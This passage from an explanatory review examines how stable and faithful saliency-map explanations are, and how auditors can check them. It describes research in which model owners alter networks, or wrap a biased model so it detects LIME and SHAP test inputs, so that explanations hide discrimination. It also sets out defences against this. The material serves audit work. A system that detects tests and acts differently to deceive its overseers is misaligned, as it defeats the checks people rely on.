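| Gradient averaged over noise of up to 0.1 per marker | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) for every patient | 0 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Moderate smoothing makes the explanation ten times as stable and halves its infidelity at (1.01, 1.00), because the averaged map attributes the result to both markers. The same smoothing makes the explanation much less faithful if faithfulness means matching the gradient. The constant explanation is the most stable, but it has high infidelity for the patient at (1.01, 0.20), whose result depends almost entirely on marker A.

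#### The case for moderate smoothing

Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing reduces infidelity under certain conditions. If $\phi_k$ is the smoothed explanation, then

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi_k) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average infidelity of } \phi \text{ at nearby inputs}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to large changes varies much less between nearby inputs than the explanation's predictions do. $C_2$ is small if the errors of neighbouring explanations cancel when averaged. The printed condition, $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, is too loose, because the denominator is positive only if $C_1 < 1/4$. Even then, the theorem guarantees an improvement over the neighbourhood's average only if the fraction is below 1.

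The experiments used 50 images from each dataset. On MNIST, SmoothGrad lowered the maximum sensitivity of simple gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, it roughly halved sensitivity but barely changed infidelity, which fell from 0.25 to 0.24. These results support the claim that smoothing need not reduce faithfulness, but they are weaker evidence that smoothing greatly improves it.

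Low infidelity is also limited evidence that an explanation is correct. On ImageNet, Guided Backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, lower than simple gradients, even though its maps barely change when the network's weights are scrambled. Yeh and colleagues also trained two networks on captioned pictures of birds and frogs. One relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people tried to tell from the maps which part a network used. They were right 47% of the time with simple gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than guessing, although SmoothGrad had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimises infidelity for this choice between picture and caption.

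#### The case for a trade-off

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model has robust explanations without any loss of faithfulness. The model must be robust in a stronger sense than keeping the same label when the input changes slightly, as the model with two markers shows. For other models, averaging explanations over nearby inputs makes them strictly more robust but can also make them less faithful, as Tan and Tian prove for SmoothGrad.

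According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness is the same as gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the comparison uses straight-line distance. In that setting, Tan and Tian's result and that of Yeh and colleagues can both be true, because smoothing moves the explanation away from the exact gradient at one point but can still improve its predictions for larger changes to the input.

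Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, also measure the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, and prove an upper bound on it that grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise. In their analysis, smoothing improves a different kind of stability by making the map change less when the network is trained on different data. They recommend less smoothing for finding out why a network misclassified an image, and more for learning about the subject of the images, such as a disease.

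Kiourti and colleagues found what looks like the same trade-off when they compared eight methods. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness by their measure but had the lowest faithfulness, while integrated gradients and gradient × input had low robustness but higher faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by setting random groups of pixels to a baseline value and correlating the drop in the class score with the sum of those pixels' attributions.

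This test favours methods that multiply by the input. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ at (10, 0.1), the gradient (1, 1) gives the slopes correctly, but removing $x_1$ lowers the score 100 times as much as removing $x_2$. Gradient × input gives (10, 0.1), which matches the drops. For this reason, Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing methods that multiply by the input separately from those that don't. SmoothGrad may have done badly partly because it averages plain gradients, so the ranking is weak evidence that smoothing caused the poor result. A better test would compare integrated gradients with and without smoothing.

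### Reporting robustness and faithfulness together

Tadesse and colleagues make the balance explicit by choosing the explanations that minimise a weighted sum of penalties. For two nearby inputs with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, a simple version is

$$\lambda_F\big(\|\phi_1 - g_1\|^2 + \|\phi_2 - g_2\|^2\big) + \lambda_R\|\phi_1 - \phi_2\|^2$$

With equal weights and gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best explanations are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). A larger $\lambda_R$ brings them closer together. In the paper's experiments, adjusting the noise in SmoothGrad did not give such predictable control. Only a linear model can have explanations that are ideal on every property the paper considers.

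How much to prioritize faithfulness over robustness depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when checking a model against rules, and with robust ones when reasoning about what would happen in new cases. An auditor looking for a forbidden feature should therefore not give up much faithfulness for a more stable explanation.

Results from a single faithfulness measure can mislead. The usual scores track how a prediction changes as the pixels ranked most important are deleted or restored. Gan and Ji found that one version of their stabilising method slightly worsened these scores for two attribution methods, but did significantly better on versions of the scores that also include noisy inputs. A report on both stability and faithfulness should therefore state how the faithfulness test changed the input, and give both results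 at several strengths of smoothing, including none.

The report should include a constant map and an edge detector for comparison. If a product's heatmaps are no more faithful than these, high stability doesn't count in their favour. The auditor should also count the heatmaps that are both stable and faithful. If 90% are stable and 90% are faithful, anywhere from 80% to 90% could be both.

Smoothing may also give less protection than a test with added noise suggests. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that smoothed explanations mainly resist additive attacks, which add a small number to each pixel. An attacker who combined these with other kinds of change could still manipulate the explanations.

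### Models altered by their owners

A model owner who wants to pass an audit can choose a convenient attribution method, or even alter the network until its explanations look harmless.

#### Misleading heatmaps with nearly the same accuracy

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet networks with an extra training goal for their heatmaps. In one experiment, the goal was to highlight the frame of the picture, whatever the picture contained. The table gives the results when this goal concerned Grad-CAM, based on 10,000 images for the heatmaps:

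| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Heatmaps successfully altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 82% |

The researchers tried to swap the explanations for "elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures that contained both. This worked for about 95% of the test pictures with VGG19 and LRP, but hardly at all with DenseNet121. The researchers set the threshold for success themselves. In a separate example with census records, LRP gave high scores to race and sex in an income model. Fine-tuning the model removed these high scores and left its accuracy essentially the same.

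The usual robustness test would probably score the networks that highlight the frame highly. A map that always shows the frame is nearly constant, so a small perturbation of the picture changes it little. Grad-CAM also passes the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues, because those tests examine the method on an honestly trained network. Such cases weaken the argument in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. Robustness can help filter out erratic explanations, but a network's owner can also produce it deliberately.

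Heo and colleagues tested several possible protections. Adding noise to the weights did not reveal the alteration, because the altered and original networks lost accuracy in much the same way. An adversarially trained network could be altered too. SmoothGrad was more resistant. Making its maps convincingly false lowered VGG19's top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct label is among the network's five best guesses) by about 10 percentage points, though an owner who could accept that loss would still succeed.

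A faithfulness test exposed one altered network. Heo and colleagues removed pixels in order of importance and recorded the effect on the prediction. When they followed the original network's maps, the predictions of the original and altered networks worsened by almost the same amount, so both still relied on similar evidence. Following the altered network's maps worsened its predictions less than removing pixels at random did. They write that a regulator could not detect a hidden bias without the original model or the training data. But the comparison with random removal requires neither, and it would at least show that the maps are wrong.

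#### A biased model that recognises the test

Slack and colleagues (2020) hid a biased model from LIME and SHAP in experiments that included the COMPAS records. Many of the altered records that these methods create look unlike any real person's. The researchers built a system that detects such records and passes them to a harmless model, while the biased model decides real cases. LIME and SHAP then mostly describe the harmless model.

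A robustness test can miss this disguise. If the tester slightly changes a real applicant's record, the biased model still makes the decision, but LIME again generates unrealistic records and describes the harmless model, so the explanation remains stable but wrong. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing decisions for real applicants who are alike except for race or sex, because the system then has no unrealistic records to detect. This requires enough similar applicants, and differences that the data don't record can still affect the comparison.

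#### The same decisions with different explanations

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that such manipulation is possible very generally. The proof assumes that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input. Photographs of clothes, for example, are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel patterns. The data determine how a classifier must behave along the surface but not how its score changes in directions that lead off it, and gradients include those directions.

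If the data lie exactly on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional input space, then for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that makes identical predictions on all the data and whose explanation is close to the target. The average squared error is at most $d/D$, with all scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For 3,072-dimensional inputs and a 30-dimensional surface, this bound is about 0.01. The theorem covers simple gradients, gradient × input and one version of LRP. Its assumption about the data is common but hard to verify.

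For example, a loan model gives gender (1 for men and −1 for women) a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so the gradient reveals severe discrimination. The bank then adds taxes as a feature, and everyone pays exactly 40% of income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decisions. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the decisions now seem to depend mainly on income and taxes.

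The new model is linear, so its gradient explanation is the same for every input and passes any robustness test. Suppose the bank approves any score above zero, and a man with an income of 1 on the model's scale scores 1.0. If the tester changes his income and taxes independently by up to 0.01, about 45% of the perturbed copies score too low for approval. The usual procedure discards these copies because their label has changed, and the explanations of the remaining copies are identical. Reporting the share of discarded copies would show that something is wrong.

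Anders and colleagues also altered image networks so that the explanation for every picture resembled the number 42. The explanations had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to this target, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. A single altered network produced misleading explanations with all three methods: simple gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients.

The defence proposed by Anders and colleagues keeps only the part of an explanation that runs along the surface on which the data lie. In the loan example, the scores for both the original and the altered model are then about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, so the discrimination is visible again. These explanations were also considerably harder to manipulate when the alteration targeted them directly. However, the defence requires an estimate of the surface. Estimating it for the small photographs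 in CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and Anders and colleagues say that doing so for ImageNet takes a lot of computation and is challenging.

### The access an auditor needs

An auditor who receives only finished heatmaps can do little more than judge whether they look plausible. More access allows stronger checks:

| Access | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Running the system on chosen inputs | Remove highlighted areas and compare the effect with random removal; compare decisions for similar real cases; count perturbed copies whose label changes |
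| The network's weights | Compute explanations with other methods, including SmoothGrad; repeat the randomisation test |
| A sample of the training data | Estimate the data surface and project the explanations onto it |
| The full training data and earlier versions of the network | Repeat the training with shuffled labels; compare heatmaps before and after fine-tuning |

To test faithfulness, an auditor must at least be able to run the system. That would have been enough to catch the altered network in the removal experiment by Heo and colleagues. However, a system like the one Slack and colleagues built could also detect an X-ray with a blanked-out patch and treat it differently from an unaltered one. The auditor should therefore also run unaltered cases from the hospital's or bank's own records through the installed system that makes the real decisions.
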